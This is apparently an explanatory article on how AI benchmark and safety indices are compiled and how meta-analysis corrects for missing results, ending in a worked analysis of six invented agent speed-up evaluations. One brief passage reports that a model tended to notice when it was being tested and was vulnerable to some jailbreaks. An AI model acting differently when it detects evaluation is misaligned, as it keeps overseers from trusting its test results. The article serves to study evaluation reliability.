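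| Correlated bifactor | The same, with related benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. AUC measures how well the structure separates right from wrong answers among those not used in the fit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The independent structure predicts well but has the worst misfit, because it rules out any correlation between benchmarks. The most flexible structure has the lowest misfit but predicts poorly, which suggests it partly fits noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on all three measures. The single-ability structure comes fairly close to it, so Epoch AI's simplification is reasonable for an overall trend. The benchmark-specific part also matters when choosing a model for a particular job.

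None of the six structures fully explained the answers. Some pairs of questions remained correlated, and the flexible structures still fit well after the questions were shuffled between benchmarks. People compiling an index therefore can't find near-duplicates from benchmark names alone.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by their estimated general ability, after allowing for differences between contributors and types of training. The new ranking resembled the old one overall (a correlation of 0.86), and about 90% of the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Many entries on that leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so its top ranks may be less stable than those of a leaderboard of separately trained models.

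### One model, several totals

The choices made in compiling an index are easiest to see when they change. The table shows the highest score reported on each successive version of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Version | Introduced | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 50 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) |
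| 4.3 | September 2026 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

Plotted as a single line, these figures would appear to show AI ability collapsing twice within a year. The first drop came from a redesign that, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, was meant to restore room for improvement after leading models had mastered the old tests.

Changing the evaluations in an index can change a model's score substantially. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August, but 51 on version 4.3. Between those scores, version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Version 4.3 then replaced two agent benchmarks, one of them with a harder edition. Evaluations that were new since August made up 40% of the total weight. An earlier change of graders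 had a much smaller effect. Version 4.1.1 replaced three graders and updated one set of tasks, which shifted most models by less than a point and none by more than 2.7.

There is no fixed conversion between versions of the index, because models' scores drop by different amounts. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 4.3, a drop of ten points, while Opus 5 dropped twelve (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

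A new version of an index can also change the gap between two models. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described the model's performance on the index as similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, Astra leads by 53 to 47. The new Terminal-Bench accounts for 1.9 of those six points, since Astra leads on it by 19.2 percentage points and its weight is 10%. Astra's Artificial Analysis page later gave it 57 and used the category names of version 5.0. That version replaced or reweighted about half of the index, so the extra four points are poor evidence that Astra itself improved.

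Artificial Analysis applies each new version of its index to the models it lists, so the scores on its site on any one day are comparable. Quoting an old score beside a new one without the version numbers can mislead readers.

### Indices of safety

Compilers of safety indices have even more freedom, because "safe" can describe a model's answers, its dangerous abilities or the conduct of its developer. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, introduced on 1 December 2026, assesses answers. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. Outsiders can run the public evaluations themselves, but for the fifth they depend on what the company releases.

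The index is meant to measure the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the weight given to each can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 90%. With equal weights, the second leads by 85.0 to 82.5. If refusals count three times as much, the first leads by 88.8 to 82.5. A hospital and a novelist could reasonably want different weights, and neither can use the total without knowing which ones the compiler chose. The compiler also chooses which evaluations to include, and an index of refusals is little help in judging an agent that causes damage while carrying out a harmless request.

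The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has a risk index, on which a lower score is better. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model of the time because it had the lowest score. The same issue mentioned that the model was somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and tended to notice when it was being tested, so it would have been more cautious to say only that the model scored lowest on this index.

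The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which selects indicators, selects companies and collects evidence in separate steps, and has an independent review panel. Much of its evidence concerns policies and conduct, so it can cover things that no benchmark measures, such as whether a company's safety framework has quantitative thresholds. Every edition has a cut-off date. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so a grade quoted from it in December would miss six months of a company's behaviour.

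### Checks that a compiler can publish

A compiler can show how much a ranking depends on the weights by recomputing it with different weights. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53, but Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 59.1% to 52.0%. If the totals are exactly equal, doubling that benchmark's weight to 20% and shrinking the others in proportion would put Astra ahead by 0.8 points. Because the published totals are rounded to whole numbers, the true gap could be about a point larger or smaller.

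A more informative check is to draw thousands of sets of weights from a range users would accept and report how often each model comes first. A model that leads on every benchmark will come first every time. The compiler still has to justify the range, and near-duplicate benchmarks distort this check too, because even with random weights, the ability they all measure gets more influence.

Removing one benchmark at a time is simpler and needs no range. Without Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 would lead Astra by 0.8 points, again assuming an exact tie. Benchmarks that largely repeat one another should be removed together, as should a pair of extreme scores.

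Outsiders can run these checks if the compiler publishes every model's score on every benchmark, including decimals, along with the exact conversion formulas. Category scores are not enough. Raschka shows the official total beside a profile of the four categories in his gallery of language models, but warns readers not to reconstruct the total from the profile.

Researchers who use an index can repeat their analysis with a different one. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, did this with Arena ratings and with the Artificial Analysis index in place of Epoch AI's index. Its two main results kept the same direction with the Artificial Analysis index, although that index could be applied to only 55% of the 18,574 papers.

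When some models have missing scores, the compiler can add a comparison on a fixed set of benchmarks for which every compared model has a score. This removes any advantage from skipping a hard test, but it can leave little data. In the 1,324 scores behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model has results on about seven of the 38 benchmarks. If the gaps were random, two models would share only one or two benchmarks, though models from the same period probably share more.

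A common set also helps when an index changes. AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf were in both versions 4.3 and 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. An average over those four, with constant weights and scoring rules, would let readers compare a model from September with one from November. It would work for only a few versions, until the best models approached full marks.

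## Statistical tests and corrections for missing results

Outsiders who have only the published results can look for signs that others are missing. Medical researchers have developed tests and corrections for this, most of them based on how selection by statistical significance works. A result usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so an imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach significance. If non-significant results stay unpublished, the small studies that are published will tend to report large effects.

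### Funnel plots and the methods built on them

A funnel plot puts each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Estimates from small studies scatter more widely than those from large ones, so a complete set of results should look like an upside-down funnel. An empty corner at the bottom suggests that small studies with unwelcome results are missing.

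Egger's test measures the asymmetry with a regression in which each study has the weight 1/SEᵢ²:

xᵢ = a + b × SEᵢ + error

In a symmetrical funnel plot, the slope b is about zero. If b differs significantly from zero, the results of imprecise studies differ systematically from those of precise ones.

Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme results on the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, then finds their centre. It then puts the removed results back and adds an invented mirror image of each. If the centre is 2, the mirror image of a removed result of 7 is −3.

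PET (the precision-effect test) fits the same line as Egger's test and takes the intercept a, the expected result of a study with no sampling error, as the corrected effect. PEESE, a variant, replaces SEᵢ with SEᵢ² because selection hardly affects very precise studies of a real effect. Analysts usually report PEESE if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero, and PET otherwise.

Suppose a new method adds 2 points to an agent's success rate, and researchers publish every significant gain but only a fifth of their other results. The published record contains five large studies with a standard error of 1 and five small ones with a standard error of 4. On average, the large studies will report a gain of 2.5 and the small ones 3.7, for a precision-weighted mean of 2.6. PEESE lowers this mean to 2.4 and PET lowers it to 2.1. But the PET estimate has about twice the standard error of the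 uncorrected mean, so a single PET estimate could easily miss the true gain by a point or more. Egger's test would detect the asymmetry only about 15% of the time, and would need roughly 200 such studies to detect it 80% of the time.

### Selection models and the p-curve

A selection model estimates the chance of publication directly. It starts from the random-effects model, in which results follow a normal distribution φ with mean μ and variance SEᵢ² + τ², and multiplies this by a weight w that depends on the p-value:

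likelihood of xᵢ = φ(xᵢ; μ, SEᵢ² + τ²) × w(pᵢ) / Iᵢ

Iᵢ = ∫ φ(x; μ, SEᵢ² + τ²) × w(p(x)) dx

In the simplest version, w is 1 for significant results in the expected direction and ω for all others. Iᵢ is the average chance that a study of this precision gets published, relative to the chance for a significant one. A computer finds the values of μ, τ and ω that best fit the published results. In the example above, ω is 0.2 and a small study has a 7% chance of reaching significance, so Iᵢ is 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.26, which means that nearly three small studies are missing for every one in print.

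The model assumes that studies are independent, that true effects are normally distributed and that w has the right shape. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) avoids relying on one shape by fitting several selection models, along with PET, PEESE and models that assume no bias. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predict the data better.

The p-curve method uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, p-values below 0.05 are evenly spread, so 20% of them fall below 0.01. If each study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about 54% do. The method assumes that all significant results are equally likely to appear, and that researchers did not adjust their analyses until the p-value fell just below 0.05.

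### How often the methods go wrong

Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, simulated 300 published results with and without selection. In the simulation with selection, 57% of the results were significant, and the ordinary random-effects model and PET failed to reproduce the sharp jump in the number of results at the significance threshold. A selection model and RoBMA reproduced it much better. RoBMA estimated that 868 studies were missing, but the interval ran from 399 to 2,002, so the estimate was very uncertain even with 300 results.

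One simulated data set per condition can't establish an error rate. Many Labs 2 provides a better check on false alarms because its many laboratories repeated psychology experiments and reported every result, which rules out publication bias. Bartoš and Schimmack analysed 28 of these experiments with RoBMA and found moderate evidence of publication bias in three, a false-alarm rate of 11% (Wilson interval 4% to 27%).

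The methods can also disagree about the same studies. In a meta-analysis of 37 trials that tried to change people's behaviour by comparing them with other people, Egger's test found no significant asymmetry, but RoBMA reduced the effect from 0.17 standard deviations to −0.01. For pandemic learning losses, *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) reports that a selection model's estimate was much closer than PEESE's to the uncorrected mean of −0.14. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2023) warns that most correction methods do not perform well across research conditions, such as different amounts of heterogeneity.

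There is no safe minimum number of studies. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, applied Egger's test and trim-and-fill only to comparisons with at least ten studies, and reported no substantial concerns. The earlier example with ten studies showed that a reassuring result from so few is weak evidence. Bartoš and Schimmack consider 10 to 30 results usually too few for their own visual check.

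### How far corrections moved estimates of AI's effects

These methods apply most directly to studies of people using AI, which resemble medical trials. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Subject | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and learning performance | 0.87 (0.68 to 1.05) | 0.38 (−0.04 to 0.94) |
| AI and learning, 67 meta-analyses | about 0.6 | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.32) |
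| Generative AI and mathematics learning | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.72) | 0.50 (0.00 to 0.72) |
| AI coding tools and productivity | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) | no change |

The ChatGPT estimate comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, which Bartoš and Schimmack reanalysed with RoBMA. True effects varied so much between the 42 trials that the corrected average is compatible with no benefit or a large one. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes numerous data extraction errors, which no correction for missing studies can repair. The journal's editors retracted the meta-analysis in April 2026.

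*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pooled 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, and correcting for missing results reduced the average effect by about two-thirds. Similar corrections cut the median effect by 46% in medicine, 30% in psychology and 65% in economics, according to *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (Bartoš, 2024).

Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, found no evidence of publication bias in 37 studies of mathematics learning. Correcting for publication bias barely changed their average, but it lowered the bottom of the interval from 0.32 to zero. Comparing only the averages would therefore hide how much less certain the result became.

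In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) found strong funnel-plot asymmetry for coding tools (Egger's test, p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill added no studies. They suggest that real differences between studies caused the asymmetry. This is plausible, since the effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. If the laboratory experiments were also the least precise, this difference alone would make the funnel plot asymmetric. But trim-and-fill is too unreliable with such varied results to rule out missing studies, and a selection model would have been a useful second check.

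Corrections can also shrink estimates too much. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that RoBMA pulls estimates towards zero both through its prior assumptions about effect size and through the weight it gives to models with no effect. A corrected estimate near zero may therefore mean only that the data are uninformative.

### Asymmetry without any missing results

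Skewed scores can tilt a funnel even when every study is published, because an extreme value raises both a sample's mean and its standard error, as it did for system A. Suppose ten laboratories each draw ten tasks from the same large pool as before, in which one task in ten has a speed-up of 60 and the true mean is 7.31. A typical set of results would be:

| Extreme scores in the sample | Laboratories | Mean speed-up | Standard error |
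|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.2 | 7.8 |

No laboratory withheld any results, and the plain average of the ten means is exactly right. Egger's regression nevertheless gives a slope of 1.2 with a p-value of about 0.001, which looks like strong evidence of suppressed results, and PET then wrongly adjusts the speed-up to 1.35.

Pass rates have a related problem because their standard error depends on the score. On a 100-question test, the standard error is 5 points for a score of 50% and 3 points for a score of 90%. Above 50%, higher scores are more precise, which tilts the funnel plot the other way and can hide real selection.

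One remedy is to replace the standard error in Egger's regression with 1/n, where n is the sample size. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of psychology experiments, did this because its effect sizes and standard errors were linked, and got very similar results with both measures. The change would matter a great deal for the ten laboratories because they all ran ten tasks, so 1/n does not vary and cannot produce a false slope.

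### Why benchmark tables are a poor fit

A funnel plot across benchmarks provides little evidence about missing scores. Researchers choose the sample size of each medical trial, but a benchmark has the same number of questions for every developer, and that number often reflects how hard the questions are to write. CritPt, for example, has far fewer research problems than AA-Omniscience has knowledge questions. If a model does worse on short benchmarks than on long ones, this is probably because the short ones are harder.

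Developers also seldom report p-values, and they probably care more about whether their model comes first. A selection model can allow for this by letting w depend on whether the developer's model scored higher than its rival. Suppose two models are equally good and the measured difference between them has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer of one publishes every win and a quarter of its losses, its model's published lead will average 1.4 points. RoBMA already includes models of selection based on the direction of a result.

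The small number of independent results is a bigger obstacle. A model release may list a dozen benchmarks, but the scores are unlikely to be independent because they all come from the same model. Estimates of μ, τ and ω from a dozen correlated scores would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

### Tests that use outside results

Outsiders can often run a missing AI evaluation themselves, which allows more direct checks on selective reporting than are possible in medicine.

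Outsiders can compare first-party and third-party scores for the same model, benchmark and settings. If developers report only their best runs, their scores will tend to be higher than the third-party ones. If neither source tended to score higher, 12 pairs would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. But few such pairs exist (180 in the *Evaluation Cards* records), and a difference in test software can produce the same pattern. The comparison also can't detect benchmarks that developers left out.

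An outsider can formally test whether a developer omitted benchmarks selectively by running the model and its main rival on all the benchmarks, then comparing the omitted ones with the rest. Suppose a developer reports eight of 12 benchmarks, and the four it omitted are the four on which its model does worst relative to the rival. There are 495 ways to choose four benchmarks from 12, so if the developer had chosen at random, the probability of this result would be about 0.2%. The test needs no standard errors or assumptions about the distribution of scores, but it does need a fair list of candidate benchmarks, such as all those in the developer's previous release, because an outsider who picks the "omitted" benchmarks freely could produce the same result.

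Anyone with a complete list of studies can also test whether reporting depends on the outcome. TESS, a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists, keeps such a list. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that a study of TESS found strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results.

### Does disclosure of cost depend on the outcome?

Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, tested for this kind of association in published comparisons between neural networks and older methods of scientific analysis. AI replaced the older method in 1,122 of these comparisons, but only 435 of the 1,122 (39%) gave figures for how much computing both methods used. Authors might leave out figures that make AI look bad.

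Manso and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if two characteristics are unrelated. They found no link between whether AI performed better and whether the paper disclosed a numerical cost (chi-squared 0.055, p = 0.814). With this many comparisons, the test could still miss a difference in disclosure rates of up to about 6 percentage points, or about 12 if comparisons from the same paper count as one observation.

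The test does not address the most obvious concern, which is that authors hide embarrassing costs, because they would do so whether or not AI performed well. The published tables allow a rough check. Papers gave numerical costs in about 196 of the 393 comparisons in which AI cost no more than the older method (50%), but in only 239 of the 729 in which it cost more (33%). These counts give a chi-squared of about 31, but that treats the comparisons as independent, and they come from at most 268 papers. Scaling the result down to 268 independent observations still gives about 7.5 (p = 0.006).

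Differences between fields, rather than selective reporting, account for about 6 of the 17 percentage points in the gap. AI is usually cheaper than physical simulation and more expensive than traditional statistics, and papers on simulation report numerical costs more often in general. Other differences between fields may explain more of the gap, but the published figures are consistent with some authors withholding unfavourable costs.

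The test also can't detect comparisons that are missing from the data set. Manso and colleagues excluded papers that gave no indication of cost, and the data set also lacks unpublished experiments.

### Bounds on the true average

When nobody can run the missing tests, a reader can still calculate how much the missing scores could change the average. Suppose a developer tests a model on 12 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 and reports eight scores with an average of 80. If the four missing scores are all 0, the average over all 12 is (8 × 80 + 4 × 0)/12 = 53.3. If they are all 100, it is 86.7. The width of this range equals the share of scores that are missing (one third) times the length of the scale (100 points).

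These bounds hold whatever the reason for the omission. Further assumptions narrow them:

| Assumption about the four missing scores | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 53.3 | 86.7 |
| At least 25, the score from guessing on four-option questions | 61.7 | 86.7 |
| From 60, the previous model's score on each, to 80 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| The same, but an outsider measures two of them at 62 and 66 | 74.0 | 77.3 |

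The floor of 60 assumes that the new model is no worse than its predecessor on any of the four tests. This is usually reasonable, but a developer might omit a benchmark because its new model did worse on it. The ceiling of 80 assumes that the developer did not hide scores better than its reported average, which could be wrong if the missing benchmarks are easy ones on which every rival scores 95. Measuring even two of the missing scores replaces some of these assumptions with evidence, and is particularly valuable if the outsider picks them at random.

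Bounds are also useful for testing a ranking. If a rival averages 78 on all 12 benchmarks, the first model, whose eight reported scores total 640, leads only if its four missing scores average more than (12 × 78 − 640)/4 = 74. A reader can judge whether that is plausible without estimating the missing scores. When scores have no maximum, as with speed-ups and profits, only the lower bound is available. When losses are possible and have no limit, neither bound is available.

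An analyst can also calculate a worst case for a meta-analysis by assuming that researchers are far more likely to publish significant favourable results than others, and pooling only the others. The three invented studies of a prompting method had a fixed-effect average of 2.0. Only the gain of 1 point is not significant, so the worst-case estimate is 1.0, with an interval from −1 to 3. If significant favourable results were four times as likely to be published, the analyst would divide their weights by four and get 1.3. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* uses a range of such ratios because nobody knows the true one.

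## A worked analysis of six results

The invented data set below combines extreme scores, unpublished rubrics and possible selective reporting, as real collections of results often do. Six evaluations measure how much faster programmers finish tasks with an AI agent, and each reports the natural logarithm of the speed-up with its standard error (SE).

| Evaluation | Rubric | Log speed-up (SE) | Speed-up | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
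|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Public | 0.10 (0.10) | 1.11 | 28% | 21% |
| P2 | Public | 0.20 (0.10) | 1.22 | 28% | 21% |
| P3 | Public | 0.15 (0.10) | 1.16 | 28% | 21% |
| U1 | Unpublished | 0.60 (0.20) | 1.82 | 7% | 15% |
| U2 | Unpublished | 0.70 (0.20) | 2.01 | 7% | 15% |
| U3 | Unpublished | 1.50 (0.40) | 4.48 | 2% | 7% |

The analyst should first settle the question, the scale and the main model. The question here is by what factor the agent typically speeds up a task, so a logarithmic scale is suitable. Mikolajewicz and Komarova measure how much the results differ before selecting a model, but Deeks and colleagues warn that a test for heterogeneity should never decide between a fixed-effect and a random-effects model. Deeks and colleagues' advice is safer here because six evaluations with different tasks are unlikely to share one true speed-up, whatever the test result. The main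 analysis therefore uses a random-effects model, with the fixed-effect result as a comparison.

### From the plain mean to the random-effects estimate

The plain mean of the six speed-ups is:

(1.11 + 1.22 + 1.16 + 1.82 + 2.01 + 4.48) / 6 = 1.97

U3 accounts for 38% of that total, and without it the mean is 1.46. Averaging the logarithms with equal weights gives 0.542, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.72.

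The fixed-effect weights are 1/SE², which is 100 for each public evaluation, 25 for U1 and U2, and 6.25 for U3:

(100 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.60 + 25 × 0.70 + 6.25 × 1.50) / 356.25 = 0.244

The exponential of 0.244 is 1.28, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.42. The three public evaluations have 84% of the weight, so this value is close to their average.

The weighted squared distances from 0.244 add up to Q, which gives I²:

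Q = 2.07 + 0.19 + 0.88 + 3.17 + 5.20 + 9.86 = 21.4

I² = (21.4 − 5) / 21.4 = 77%

If all six evaluations had the same true speed-up, Q would be about 5. U3 contributes almost half of Q, although it has only 2% of the weight.

The I² of 77% is imprecise, with a common approximate interval running from 48% to 90%. I² can also be biased when there are few studies. Von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, calculated that with seven studies and true heterogeneity of 80%, I² would average only 52%. I² also depends on the size of the studies, as *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* points out. If every evaluation here had the same result but half the standard error, I² would rise to 94%, although the speed-ups would be no further apart.

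The between-study variance τ² is more useful because it is on the scale of the results:

τ² = (21.4 − 5) / (356.25 − 87.8) = 0.061

Here 87.8 is the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of the weights. Adding 0.061 to each squared standard error changes the weights to 14.1 for each public evaluation, 9.9 for U1 and U2, and 4.5 for U3:

(14.1 × 0.45 + 9.9 × 1.30 + 4.5 × 1.50) / 66.6 = 0.390

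(The 0.45 and 1.30 are sums of the results that share a weight.) The random-effects estimate is a speed-up of 1.48. Its standard error is 1/√66.6, or 0.123, which gives a 95% interval from 1.16 to 1.88.

Using random effects moved the estimate from 1.28 to 1.48 because it more than doubled the weight of the unpublished evaluations, from 16% to 37%. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues describe a medical example in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*. Among trials of magnesium after heart attacks, one very large trial had 90% of the fixed-effect weight and found no benefit. A random-effects analysis gave the small trials more influence and made the treatment look beneficial. A later trial found no effect on deaths. This is a good reason to report both estimates, though it does not prove that U1 to U3 are wrong.

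### An interval that allows for having six studies

The interval from 1.16 to 1.88 is calculated as if τ² were known, but six results are too few to estimate it well. Deeks and colleagues note that Cochrane's software now uses a different estimator, restricted maximum likelihood, by default. For these data it gives a τ² of 0.125, twice as large, and a speed-up of 1.55.

The Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman (HKSJ) method keeps the estimate of 1.48 but bases its standard error on how far the results actually lie from it:

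SE² = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)² / ((k − 1) Σ wᵢ) = 9.47 / (5 × 66.6) = 0.0284

Here wᵢ are the random-effects weights, μ is 0.390 and k is the number of studies. The standard error rises from 0.123 to 0.169. The method also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.57, from the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The new interval runs from 0.96 to 2.28, which includes 1, the value at which the agent makes no difference on average.

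IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, compared the ordinary and HKSJ intervals in simulations where the true average effect was zero. With five studies, about half of them large and half small, and real differences between studies, the ordinary method gave a significant result 10% to 15% of the time. The HKSJ method did so 6% to 8% of the time, much closer to the intended 5%. In 689 Cochrane meta-analyses, a quarter of the results that were significant by the ordinary method were not by HKSJ.

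The HKSJ interval can be far too wide with two or three studies and too narrow when the estimated τ² is zero. Neither condition holds for the full set of six, so HKSJ is the better main interval here. *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) recommends reporting conventional results beside it as a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with a different defensible choice.

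Both intervals concern the average speed-up. A prediction interval instead estimates the range of true speed-ups in similar evaluations:

0.390 ± 2.57 × √(0.061 + 0.123²)

The prediction interval runs from 0.73 to 3.00, so the agent might slow people down in some settings. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and no clear funnel asymmetry. These six results are clearly asymmetric and form two clusters rather than a bell curve, so the interval is only a rough guide.

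### Why a funnel test cannot help

Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for funnel asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because the tests usually have too little power to distinguish real asymmetry from chance. Low power also makes a significant result less trustworthy, because a larger share of significant results will be false alarms.

An analyst who ignored this advice and ran Egger's regression on the six results would get a slope of 4.7 and a p-value of about 0.0004. PET, which extends the same line to a standard error of zero, would then give a log speed-up of −0.32, or a speed-up factor of 0.73. This corrected estimate would mean that the agent makes programmers slower, although all six evaluations found that it made them faster.

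The regression fails because the standard errors and the rubrics vary together. Every public evaluation has a standard error of 0.10 and every unpublished one has a standard error of at least 0.20, so a line through the six points mostly reflects the gap between the two groups. Sterne and colleagues show that a funnel can be asymmetric when subgroups have different true effects, even if each subgroup's funnel is symmetrical and no study is missing.

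Testing each group separately doesn't work either. The public evaluations all have the same standard error, so their slope can't be estimated. Among the unpublished ones, the slope would depend almost entirely on U3.

### The gap between the rubric groups

Pooling each group separately with fixed-effect weights gives:

public: (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.15, a speed-up of 1.16 (1.04 to 1.30)

unpublished: (25 × 0.60 + 25 × 0.70 + 6.25 × 1.50) / 56.25 = 0.744, a speed-up of 2.11 (1.62 to 2.73)

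A speed-up of 1.16 saves about 14% of the original time, and one of 2.11 saves about 53%. The public results agree closely (I² is zero), while the unpublished ones have an I² of 52%. Using a random-effects model within each group leaves the public estimate unchanged and raises the unpublished one to 2.25.

The log estimates differ by 0.594 with a standard error of 0.145, which is about four standard errors, but that calculation ignores the disagreement among the unpublished results. With random effects the difference is about three standard errors, so chance is still an unlikely explanation if the six results are independent. A cruder check gives weaker evidence against chance. There are 20 ways to pick three results out of six, so if the labels "public" and "unpublished" had nothing to do with the results, the three highest would all be unpublished one time in 20.

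Even if chance could not explain the gap, the rubrics might not have caused it, because nobody assigned rubrics to evaluations at random. Deeks and colleagues give the example of studies finding that bone marrow transplants for leukaemia work better when they come from younger sibling donors. The patient's own age probably matters instead, since siblings tend to be close in age. Similarly, developers may keep rubrics private mainly when they test an agent on their own internal tasks. If the agent suits those tasks better, the results with unpublished rubrics would be higher under any rubric. The programmers or the version of the agent could also differ.

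Rubrics could still be the cause. A lenient rubric might count a task as finished when the code runs but still contains errors, which would make the agent look faster. Scoring the same outputs with both rubrics would test this, because the tasks, programmers and agent would be identical. If U1 to U3 fell to about 1.16 under the public rubric, the rubrics would explain the gap. If they hardly changed, the analyst should look at the tasks and programmers.

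### If each unpublished result was the best of five

Suppose each developer behind U1 to U3 tested five equally good variants of the agent and published the highest result. With independent, normally distributed errors, the best of five is on average 1.163 standard errors too high. The corrected logarithms are:

U1: 0.60 − 1.163 × 0.20 = 0.367

U2: 0.70 − 1.163 × 0.20 = 0.467

U3: 1.50 − 1.163 × 0.40 = 1.035

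Repeating the random-effects calculation on the corrected results with the original standard errors reduces τ² to 0.012 and the speed-up from 1.48 to 1.26. But the standard errors should change too, because the standard deviation of the best of five scores is only 0.669 times that of a single score. The standard errors of the corrected results are therefore 0.134, 0.134 and 0.268. These smaller errors give the unpublished results more weight, and they also raise τ² to 0.031 because the remaining disagreement is harder to attribute to chance. The estimated speed-up becomes 1.36, so correcting the results but not their standard errors would roughly double the effect of the correction.

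The HKSJ interval for the corrected estimate runs from 1.02 to 1.81. Its lower limit is higher than the 0.96 of the uncorrected analysis, although the correction lowered three results and raised none. The limit rose because the corrected results agree better with one another. The extra certainty comes entirely from the assumption about the variants, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

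The correction depends most on the assumption that the variants were equally good and had independent errors. The number of variants, five, is also a guess. If some variants were better, part of each winner's lead was real and the correction removes too much. If the variants ran on the same tasks and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be half as large and the estimate would be 1.39.

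Selection of this kind probably does not explain the whole gap between the groups. Choosing the best of five variants accounts for about 43% of the gap on the logarithmic scale. To close it completely, the analyst would have to subtract 2.67 standard errors from each unpublished result, which is the correction for choosing the best of about 160 equally good variants.

### What an honest report would print

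Deeks and colleagues suggest putting sensitivity analyses in a summary table. The random-effects rows below use the HKSJ interval.

| Analysis | Speed-up | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, fixed-effect | 1.28 | 1.15 to 1.42 | One true speed-up everywhere, which the data contradict |
| All six, random-effects | 1.48 | 0.96 to 2.28 | No selection, and rubrics that measure the same thing |
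| The same without U3 | 1.33 | 0.97 to 1.82 | U3 is faulty or irrelevant |
| Public rubrics only | 1.16 | 1.04 to 1.30 | The public tasks represent the work of interest |
| Unpublished rubrics only | 2.11 | 1.62 to 2.73 | The private rubrics are sound and nobody selected results |
| All six, best of five corrected | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.81 | Five equally good variants with independent errors |

The plain mean of 1.97 does not belong in the table, because it gives the least precise result the most influence.

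With a gap this large, an analyst might reasonably decline to publish a combined figure. Deeks and colleagues allow this because an average can mislead when studies disagree. But *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out that declining to pool does not remove the disagreement, and that a verbal summary can be more subjective. Reporting the two group estimates first and then the combined one is a sensible compromise.

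The report should also name the information that would narrow the range most. Larger public evaluations would help little. Quadrupling their size would narrow the public interval to between 1.10 and 1.23, but the unpublished estimate would still be 2.11. The outputs and scores of every variant behind U1 to U3 would be much more valuable. Outsiders could re-score the outputs with the public rubric, and they could average all the variants instead of relying on the best. A suitable conclusion would be:

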